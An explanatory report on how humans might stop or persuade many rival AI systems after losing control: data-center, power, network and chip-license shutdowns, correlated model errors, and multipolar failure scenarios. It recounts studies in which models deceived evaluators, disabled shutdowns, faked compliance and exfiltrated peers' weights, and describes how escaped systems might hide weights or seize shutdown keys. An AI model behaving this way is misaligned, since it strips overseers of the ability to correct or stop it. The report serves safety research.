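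Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. If so, shutting down only the machines they use would leave more than half of that computing power running, and escaped systems could try to move to it.

Governments could order the owners to act. The eight largest cloud companies are all based in the United States or China, according to the House of Lords Library, so those two governments have the most direct authority over them. But many of their data centers are in other countries, whose governments may want their own off-switch. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, published the text in *Alex Sobel's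 amendment*. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that the government had not endorsed the proposal, and noted that software spread over several sites might keep running after one closed. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, has since proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

### Electricity and networks

A chip stops as soon as it loses power, but a data center can usually supply its own electricity for a while. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to the American Public Power Association. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips together need a little over 10 gigawatts. Much of the backup equipment belongs to other large facilities, so we can't tell from these figures how many AI data centers could run without the grid. Most of these generators burn diesel, and data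 centers commonly store enough for a day or two, so people would have to stop fuel deliveries or shut the generators down as well as cut the grid supply.

Grid operators already control some of this equipment in emergencies. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records an order from January 24 that allowed the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to make data centers run their backup generators during a winter storm, which would relieve the grid while the data centers kept working. Stopping an AI system would instead require an order to cut off the data centers' grid power and shut down their generators.

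Texas also has a law, signed in June 2025, that comes closer to an off-switch. It lets ERCOT disconnect data centers remotely when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the law covers sites that need at least 75 megawatts, and that ERCOT must be able to isolate new sites built beside an existing power plant. Such a site might keep running after it was isolated if the plant still supplied it. The law doesn't cover a data center just under 75 megawatts, which could hold roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents at the 670 watts or so each that Epoch AI's figures imply.

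Cutting networks would separate AI systems from one another and from the people they might harm, but it would not switch them off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), considers three ways to shut down the internet.

One target is the domain name system, which turns names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the easiest part of the internet for the U.S. government to reach. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. An AI system that had saved the numerical addresses would not need the service.

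Another possibility is to interfere with the messages that networks send each other about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at nearly the same time, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change.

Workers could also disconnect the physical equipment. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Nobody could disconnect all of them quickly, but a few handle a large share of the traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Satellites and private links would still work.

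A network shutdown would probably do more damage to one system whose copies worked together across continents than to forty rival systems, each running in its own building. The rivals would lose access to their targets and trading partners, but each could still think and plan as before.

### Containing the systems before neutralizing them

Containment would cut off five things that Gruetzemacher calls "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power, in rough order of how much people would suffer without them. A system would need all five to operate worldwide, but it might survive in one region with only some of them.

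How people should cut these supplies depends on whether they lost control of the AI systems by accident or to an adversary. In an accident, no AI system is trying to defeat humans, but many automated agents might, for example, compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust it before anyone can intervene. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic controls that people install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the AI systems disconnected.

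An adversarial system would look for ways around an automatic control. Against one, officials would take increasingly severe measures, with more senior people authorizing each step, and keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures for both kinds of incident into three classes:

- Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility, for example by isolating one system.
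- Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, splitting networks or disabling robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure over a wide area, including power.

Officials should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as those measures would cause. They may have little time to move up through the classes gradually. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too large for one data center would probably involve many, so the next step up could be large.

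An incident involving rival AI systems might not be purely accidental or purely hostile. If forty of them competed for electricity, it could look like an accident, and a circuit-breaker might end it. But if even one of the forty were hostile, quickly resetting the circuit-breaker would bring it back online with the rest.

People would also have to keep a contained system from returning. Gruetzemacher describes how a system might divide its model weights among household devices and leave behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggested that people were restoring services, the program would reassemble the system. People could prevent this by leaving some services off indefinitely or replacing the network and computing equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts they would do so unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

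A shared power supply gives humans less of an advantage against many systems than it first appears. A single power cut could contain forty systems at once, but people would have to find and neutralize all forty before they could safely restore power, so the blackout would last as long as the longest search.

### What one country could do alone

Vermeer examined two measures besides shutting down the internet that the United States might take at short notice, without other countries' help, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One is to set off nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics.

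The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts across a one-centimeter wire. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, so the same wire indoors would receive about 50 volts. Large data centers may already have this kind of protection.

The pulse from each explosion could reach more than a million square kilometers, but it would exceed 75 percent of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover between them.

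Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold:

- The pulse does enough damage to the equipment the AI needs.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
- The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to survive and respond.
- Other nuclear powers do not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

Nobody can test the first assumption properly without setting off such a weapon. The third is especially doubtful, because the pulse might destroy power lines and communications while leaving protected AI systems intact. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly if the attack had to be global. If officials knew which data centers to target, they could cut the power instead.

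The other measure is to release AI tools designed to fight the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI is using and take up their processing power. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue system and delete it. Defenders could run such a tool on entire data centers, while the rogue AI might be limited to computers it could break into. But a tool independent enough to win might also escape human control, and placing strict limits on it to prevent that might cause it to lose.

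These tools would be harder to use against many systems than against one, because a method of finding and deleting one system might not work on another. But the systems might already be attacking each other, and humans might only need to help the less dangerous side.

Vermeer considers AI tools somewhat more promising than the other two measures but highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. This conclusion does not apply to every attack on infrastructure, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and anything that required long negotiations with other countries. The study is strong evidence that one government probably could not improvise a global shutdown, but much weaker evidence about a shutdown that many governments had planned together. Vermeer recommends that kind of planning.

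### What a general shutdown would cost

People depend on the same infrastructure as AI systems. Data centers handle payments, hospital records and deliveries as well as AI. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for several days could break supply chains, and that a widespread power shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. South Arkansas Reckoning's *Department of Energy tells Texas data centers to use backup emergency generators* cites an Energy Department figure that even ordinary power outages cost Americans $44 billion a year, or about $120 million a day. Nearly all Americans have power on a typical day, so a long national blackout would cost far more.

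The fastest measures are generally the most harmful. Halting chip production would hurt the economy, but it wouldn't cause water supplies to fail the next day. Cutting the power could stop unprotected AI systems immediately, but people who relied on electric medical equipment might die before a data center with full fuel tanks shut down. Leaders who knew this might wait too long to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare emergency supplies of food, medicine and power, partly so that officials would be more willing to order one when needed. These preparations would also make the threat of a shutdown more believable, which could matter in bargaining.

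Governments would also have to act together, since AI systems could move to any country that kept its data centers running. Suppose a shutdown needed ten governments, each with an independent 90 percent chance of carrying out its part. All ten would succeed only about 35 percent of the time, the same figure as for stopping ten separate AI systems. A shared supply therefore does not guarantee a single off-switch if many governments control it. Each government might also hesitate, fearing that others would keep their computers on and gain an economic or military advantage.

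This assumes that AI systems still rely on supplies that humans control. A system with its own power plant could keep running through a blackout. With robots to maintain the plant, it could do without human workers, and with a chip factory it could replace worn-out hardware. The factory would probably be the hardest to acquire, because advanced chips require materials and machines from many suppliers. A system with power and robots but no factory might therefore operate for years while its computers gradually failed.

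Shutting down shared infrastructure is dangerous when some systems depend on it less than others. If thirty-nine of the forty relied on the public grid and one had its own power plant, a blackout would remove all of that system's rivals. Humans would damage their own infrastructure and face one dominant system. Before a general shutdown, humans would need to know which system could last longest without the grid and have a separate way to stop it.

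Rival AI systems might also cooperate to protect the infrastructure they all need. Each would lose if humans closed the power stations, so the threat of a shutdown could give them a reason to defend the stations together, even if they agreed on nothing else.

### Building a switch in advance

Many of these problems would be smaller if people could stop AI hardware without cutting off everything else. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should work only while they regularly receive a coded authorization from a facility under human control. The hardware would enforce the rule so that software could not override it. Large power plants would keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass, and restarting a plant would require two people.

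AI chips could work in the same way, each holding a digital license and stopping when it expired. If licenses lasted seven days and expired at evenly spread times, refusing to renew them would stop half the chips within three and a half days and all of them within seven. Shorter licenses would let chips be stopped sooner, but a fault in the licensing service would also shut down useful computers sooner. Chips might also report their location, which would help governments find smuggled chips.

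How soon such a system became useful would depend on how quickly old chips shrank as a share of total computing power. If every new chip had the control from today and computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, controlled chips would provide about 70 percent of the total after one year and 91 percent after two. But today's chips would still be running outside the scheme, and they can already support a large population of AI systems. Chipmakers in every country would have to take part, and the control would have to withstand attempts by owners or AI systems to remove it.

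Whoever issued the licenses would be an obvious target for persuasion or theft. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, requiring several people to approve important actions, or dividing a secret among them so that no one person can use it alone. Suppose five people held keys and any three had to sign each renewal. If an AI system had an independent 5 percent chance of persuading each person, its chance of getting at least three signatures would be about 0.1 percent. The same rule would prevent one official from shutting everything down, because at least three of the five would have to refuse to sign.

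Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope more broadly that engineers could build defenses on the limits of mathematics and physics, which even a superintelligent system would have to obey. They present this as a hypothesis to test and do not expect perfect protection. Most of these defenses would need to be in place before anyone lost control.

Governments could also agree on shutdown procedures in advance. Gruetzemacher proposes international arrangements for shutting down systems in several countries at once and disconnecting infrastructure that crosses borders. Governments would have to settle who may declare an emergency, how quickly each country must respond and who decides when to restore service. Regular rehearsals would show whether the 90 percent in the earlier example was realistic.

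A serious objection is that whoever held a working switch would have power over everyone who relied on the hardware. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* recounts how the U.S. order against Fable 5 also cut off customers in other countries. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* argues that foreigners control every point at which British organizations could be cut off from the most advanced AI they use. A switch built into chips would go further, since it could also stop a country's own models. A government might use it to win a trade dispute or silence its opponents.

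Sharing the keys among countries would reduce this danger, but it would also let some countries block a shutdown that others thought urgent. If the chips needed three of five signatures to keep running, three countries that feared the economic damage of a shutdown could keep signing while the other two refused.

Countries that distrusted the arrangement could build their own chips and data centers, which would make the supply less concentrated. Even countries that supported it might have reasons to make AI harder to turn off. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict and protect American technological progress. Backup power and spare data centers that kept AI running through an enemy attack could also keep it running when its owners wanted it to stop.

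An AI system might also take control of the switch. Rival systems would have a strong reason to try, because one that controlled the licenses could keep its own chips running while shutting down the other thirty-nine systems and any AI still working for humans.

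## How independent the many systems are

People who would rather face many AI systems than one usually assume that the systems have different weaknesses, so a method that fails against one may work against another. They also assume that the systems will not protect each other from humans. Researchers have tested these assumptions on models that companies sell or publish today, but nobody can test them on systems that have escaped control.

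### Why different models fail alike

Models from different companies have a lot in common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, gives several reasons. Developers often adapt the same base model, a general model that they train further for particular jobs, and every adapted version can inherit its blind spots. Even developers who start from different base models tend to use similar designs and training methods, and overlapping data such as Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Many of their models also run on computers owned by the same few cloud firms.

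Researchers call the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled this mathematically in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found that everyone can end up worse off when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has, because they all make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related "component sharing hypothesis" that organizations using the same model, or models trained on the same data, will tend to turn away the same people.

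A hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. Up to 20 imaginary firms each picked an AI model at random to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 independent rankings, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent, of applicants would have been rejected by every firm. In the simulation, about 20 percent were. Part of that gap is reasonable, because every firm should reject someone unsuited to the job, and part arose because some firms happened to pick the same model.

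*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical defense of monoculture, argues that the comparison with crops proves little and that the usual objections either fail or are not decisive. It does accept that several algorithms provide more information than one, as long as the single algorithm is no better than each of the others. Most of this debate concerns people who rely on the algorithms. People trying to stop escaped AI systems would benefit if the systems were alike, just as a crop disease spreads most easily when all the plants are alike.

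### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

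In the larger group of models, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing a basic design added about 8. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, after the researchers allowed for these shared origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

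*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement among 15 newer models. On 305 multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Yet all fifteen models got only five of the 305 questions wrong. On another 22, at most three models were right, so at least twelve models were wrong on 27 questions, or about 9 percent. Some of the five were poor tests, since one depended on a document the models had not seen and another was ambiguous. If AI systems' other weaknesses followed the same pattern, humans would find far fewer ways to stop all the systems than to stop most of them, though they would need only one flaw that worked on every system.

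Other studies measure the correlation between models' errors. A correlation of 0 means one model's errors do not help predict another's, and 1 means their errors rise and fall exactly together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures this correlation for forecasts, *Hidden Clones* (2026) for models that interpret images, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) for ten models on 62 tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers.

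| Source | Models compared | Test | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 568 forecasts | 0.77 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 models that interpret images | Questions about images | 0.67 within a model family, 0.53 across families |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 400 pairs of answers | 0.56 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five smaller open-weight models, each used with two kinds of prompt | 1,133 pairs of answers | 0.21 |
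| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 62 tasks | 0.12 |

For comparison, human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The low figure for Claude and Gemini in the last row shows that leading models do not always fail together. But several other models in the same study had an average correlation of 0.90. The study also used only 62 tasks, so the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36.

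Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ (rho) is the average correlation. The three leading models, with ρ = 0.56, carry about as much independent information as 1.4 models. Forty equally similar models would count as only about 1.75, and no number of them could exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula measures statistical information. It does not count separate weaknesses, but it does show how little variety a large number of similar systems can add.

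The leading models had much less in common with weaker ones, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model. This could matter in a long contest between AI systems, because the strongest would be the most likely to survive and might also be the most alike. If so, humans would be more likely to find one flaw they could exploit in all the survivors, but less likely to find a survivor without the others' blind spots.

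### A dispute about the measurements

Some of the apparent similarity between models may come from the questions they are tested on. Suppose two unrelated models each get 5 percent of easy questions wrong and 55 percent of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model is wrong on 30 percent overall, so multiplying their error rates (0.3 × 0.3) suggests that both will be wrong on 9 percent of the questions. The actual figure is about 15 percent, because both models' errors are concentrated in the hard half.

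Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the kind of test results that Kim and colleagues had used. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But their method could hide real similarity. When they compared OpenAI's models only with each other, the models looked unrelated, because the calculation treated their shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. The similarity reappeared when they added models from other companies. They conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on which models the analyst includes and how the analyst expects independent models to behave.

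Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which they estimated from the small models' errors. The correlation among six leading models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. A question's difficulty for small models may differ from its difficulty for leading ones, so this result does not settle the dispute.

For recovery, the reason for a shared failure matters less than whether humans can use it. If every AI system fails at a task because the task is hard, humans can exploit that failure against all of them, at least until the systems improve. The greater problem is that these studies compared answers to questions and did not try to stop any systems. Two models might make the same mistakes about Colombian law but run on different software, with different passwords and separate power supplies. The reverse is also possible. One operation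 took down two separate networks of the Sality botnet that ran on the same code.

### When agreement is misleading

Shared errors are hard to notice because agreement looks like confirmation. In Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, Chierici, Reid and O'Callaghan explain that people normally trust a conclusion more when several reviewers reach it separately. If the reviewers are AI agents with the same blind spot, they may all be confidently wrong while the system appears to be working well.

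Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank with five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model. Criminals find a pattern of language that the base model misreads, so all five agents report fraudulent payments as legitimate. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, in which agents persuade each other to accept an error. Keeping agents apart can prevent conformity, but it cannot remove a blind spot they already share.

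Officials trying to regain control could make a similar mistake. If they asked five AI models whether any copies of an escaped system remained and all five said no, they might have little more evidence than if they had asked one. Gradient Institute recommends checking with different methods, such as human review and fixed rules, and with models trained differently.

Similar systems could also appear to be conspiring. If twenty rivals attacked the same power company on the same day, officials might suspect an alliance, even if each had independently judged it the best target. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes an experiment in which AI models kept making similar choices in coordination games even when the rewards favored different ones, whereas human players varied theirs. In the paper's own simulation of a freight market, AI agents also began by making almost the same choices, but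 whether they continued depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. Rival systems that all wanted the same data center might likewise learn to seek different ones.

### Whether AI models protect one another

People who wanted to use one AI system against another would need the first system to help, or at least not interfere. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that it might interfere even if nobody asked it to. The researchers tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5).

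Each tested model worked for an imaginary company that had asked it to evaluate another AI model or manage the server that held the other model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions did not mention protecting the other model. The tested model only learned how well the two had worked together, from sources such as company files or a stored memory.

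All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other model. They gave misleading evaluations, interfered with the shutdown, pretended to comply when they thought people were watching, or moved the other model's weights to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro moved the weights in up to 97 percent. These rates are among the highest in the study and apply only to particular models and tasks.

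The researchers varied the relationship between the tested model and the other model. In the company's records, the other model had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 if it had been a good partner, 5.2 if its record was mixed and 2.1 if it had been uncooperative. The tested models protected good partners most but sometimes protected uncooperative ones too. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1 percent when it did not.

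Yang found a similar effect in a separate experiment, reported in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown 1 percent of the time when it had no information about another model and 43 percent when it did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 percent. But of the four models in that experiment, some worked around the shutdown, some openly refused to take part, and at least one complied fully. An open refusal would be easier for humans to deal with, because they would know to find another way. In Song's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly and argued that its partner deserved an appeal.

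Critics doubt how much these experiments show. Some told Axios that the models might have recognized the situation as a simulation (*When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026). John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai argued that the models' apparent loyalty may be imitation, because models learn from human writing and humans tend to protect others. Another researcher, Peter Wallich, thought the study made AI seem too human. Yujin Potter, one of the study's researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" described an outcome, not a motive.

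The researchers offered several explanations, including role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real preference for keeping other models running. In a statement quoted in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), they suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm" or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity".

Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier experiments rarely resisted their own shutdown unless the instructions stressed how important achieving a goal was. Song told Kahn that the peer-preservation tests contained no such language. Song's team repeated some tests with software that companies use to run AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently moved the other model's weights. This makes it less likely that the original test software caused the behavior, but the situations were still invented.

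An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the original models. Models again protected good partners more than bad ones in most of the tests. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same setup, they also got different results, possibly because Google had changed the model. More reasoning before acting made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less so.

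The replication also replaced the other AI model with a human employee who would be fired after a bad evaluation. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of an AI. This is the best evidence so far against a special loyalty among AI systems. It fits a general aversion to harm, but it also fits role-play, since a model playing a kind colleague would protect both.

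A system's motive for refusing to help shut down another AI could matter a great deal after a loss of control. Systems that disliked harming anyone might refuse to help humans shut down a rival, but they might also refuse to help that rival harm humans. Systems loyal only to other AIs would be dangerous in both cases. The experiments also don't show how real competitors would behave, because the tested models had nothing to gain from the other's shutdown. A system that wanted its rival's chips would have a reason to help humans, though rivals might also form a deliberate alliance against humans.

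### Similar weaknesses and similar goals

Two AI systems can share a weakness without having the same goals. If forty companies adapted one base model to compete for the same customers, a flaw in that model might stop all forty systems, even though each served a different owner. Conversely, two companies could train very different models to protect the same forest. The models might cooperate closely, but humans would need a separate way to stop each one.

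| | Similar goals | Different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Similar weaknesses | One flaw may stop them all, and one agreement may cover them all | One flaw may stop them all, but each may need its own agreement |
| Different weaknesses | Each may need its own off-switch, but one agreement may cover them all | Each may need its own off-switch and its own agreement |

Systems with identical goals may still not act as a single party. Two copies that both aim to preserve a forest can easily cooperate. Two copies that each aim to keep themselves running also share a goal in one sense, but they will compete if there is only enough power for one. Before treating copies as a single party, humans would need to know which kind of goal the copies have.

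Similar goals are also dangerous because the systems could all turn against humans together. In the earlier example, each of forty systems had a 10 percent chance of being friendly, and the chance of having no friendly system was about 1.5 percent if their goals were independent. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that a shared training method makes all forty turn out alike. The chance of having no friendly system rises to

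0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.015, or about 19 percent.

A small chance of a common cause therefore removes most of the safety that having many systems seemed to provide. We cannot estimate that chance from tests of factual errors, because a model can be wrong about the law and still have good intentions. The peer-preservation studies are more relevant, since they found a similar tendency in models from several companies, but they covered only a narrow kind of decision.

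Friendly systems could also fail humans because they shared a weakness. If thirty of the forty wanted to protect people but all misread the signs of an attack on the water supply, thirty would help no more than one. People would do better to keep some defenders with different designs, even if those were less capable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that equally accurate models can make quite different predictions, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

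If AI systems shared a flaw that humans hoped to use as an off-switch, the systems could exploit it too. A system that found the flaw in itself could guess that its rivals also had it. It could then fix the flaw in itself and use it to attack the others, leaving humans with one dominant system that no longer had the flaw.

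## Persuasion when no one is in charge

Instead of stopping AI systems, people could try to persuade them with evidence or reasons. With forty rival systems, they would have to persuade each one separately. A more serious difficulty is that all forty might agree with the humans and still carry on as before.

Suppose each of the forty systems cools its computers with water from the same river. Drawing water earns a system 3 units a year, but the damage costs every system, including that one, 0.1 units. If all forty draw water, each ends the year with

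3 − 40 × 0.1 = −1.

If none of the systems stops, each ends with 0, so they would all be better off if they all stopped. But a system that stops alone gives up 3 units and saves itself only 0.1. So humans could convince every system that the river was dying without changing what any of them did.

An argument might still work if it changed the systems' goals. A system that gave the others' losses about three quarters of the weight it gave its own (2.9 / 3.9) would stop even if nobody else did. A rule could also work, since the systems would all stop out of self-interest if someone could charge each of them more than 2.9 units a year for drawing water. Researchers disagree about whether the main remedy for such situations is better goals in each system or better rules between them.

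### The restaurant and the production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to run to completion whichever people, companies or AI systems carry out each step. One harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person tries to rejoin them. Whoever is in front mostly chooses the route, but the person in front may change. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade the friend to leave the group.

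This suggests that humans might be able to win over forty systems at once if they could change a plan that all forty followed. But each system on the river gains by breaking a common plan, whereas the walkers want to stay together, so they keep to a new plan once the group has adopted it. Persuading a whole group should therefore work best when its members mainly need to match one another, such as when choosing a currency to trade in.

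Critch's main example, the "production web", is more like the river. It unfolds as follows:

1. Competing software firms sell AI tools that advise managers and soon do most of their work, sometimes even the chief executive's.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry automate more.
3. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another and with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without any other companies.
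4. One of these companies develops AI that does engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with generous payments.
5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that showed what the companies were doing.
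6. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case that the companies harm consumers. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet.
7. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and people depend on them too much, for anyone to close them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

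The story ends the same way even when the details change. In one variant, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich. Stricter countries then relax theirs or lose influence. People ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In a faster variant, automated organizations start covering the Earth with factories early in the second year. Most people are delighted because the organizations have given away houses and cars. Three of the organizations divide up the Earth to avoid fighting each other.

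In these stories, some of the people in charge become worried, but their worry makes no difference because a manager who refuses the software loses business to one who accepts it. Critch recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside and reducing the competitive pressure between companies.

### Would companies with loyal AI end up there?

Several researchers who replied to the post thought that misalignment was the root of the problem. If a company's owners starve while its factories run at full speed, they reasoned, its AI must have stopped working for them. A company whose AI truly served its owners could automate, trade and grow as other companies do, but it would use its wealth for things its owners wanted, such as food and clean air. Its automated chief executive would tell the board where the competition was heading and ask for help in avoiding that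 outcome.

The critics also doubted that looking after people would cost a company enough to matter. One of them imagined an investor who saves and reinvests 95 percent of income in an economy where the average is 99 percent. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the critic estimated, the investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the loss is even smaller, because the investor keeps

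10,000^(95/99 − 1), or about 69 percent of the original share.

Another critic pointed out that a few governments control much of the world's economy and have regulated companies for far weaker reasons than survival. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that the race would kill them, these governments would have the motive and the power to stop it.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive might at first meet the board regularly to check that its decisions were what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell it to hold fewer, even after it warned that its decisions would drift from the board's wishes. Every board might wish that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that kept them while others did not would fall behind. Agreements between companies could make matters worse, because companies would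 find it easier to agree on simple aims, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as protecting human values.

The critics see a central example of misalignment in an AI that keeps its board content from day to day while moving further and further from what the board really wants. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "misalignment" means. The rest is about how much a company loses by keeping its AI answerable to people, which nobody has measured. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competing societies would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single system. One critic thought that reasonably loyal and honest AI would remove most of the risk in either case.

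The size of that loss would also determine how long successful persuasion lasted. Suppose humans persuade twelve of forty equal systems to leave some resources for people, while the other twenty-eight keep growing by 10 percent a year. If the concession cuts the twelve systems' growth to 5 percent, their share of the total falls from 30 percent to about 14 percent in twenty years. If it cuts their growth only to 9.6 percent, their share is still above 28 percent after the same period.

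After a loss of control, people would also need to know whether the AI systems cared about humans but were trapped in a race, or did not care about humans at all. Systems that cared might be won over by a proposed rule that bound everyone. Systems that did not care would want such a rule only if it protected something they needed themselves.

### Institutions that drift

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that an institution can also stop responding to people without anyone deciding that it should. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need workers. That need fades as AI takes over the work. A welfare office, for example, might replace its clerks one at a time, always because software was cheaper. The clerks might have complained when a rule hurt someone, but after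 they left, nobody would. A citizen could then convince the minister and still see no change in how the office treated people.

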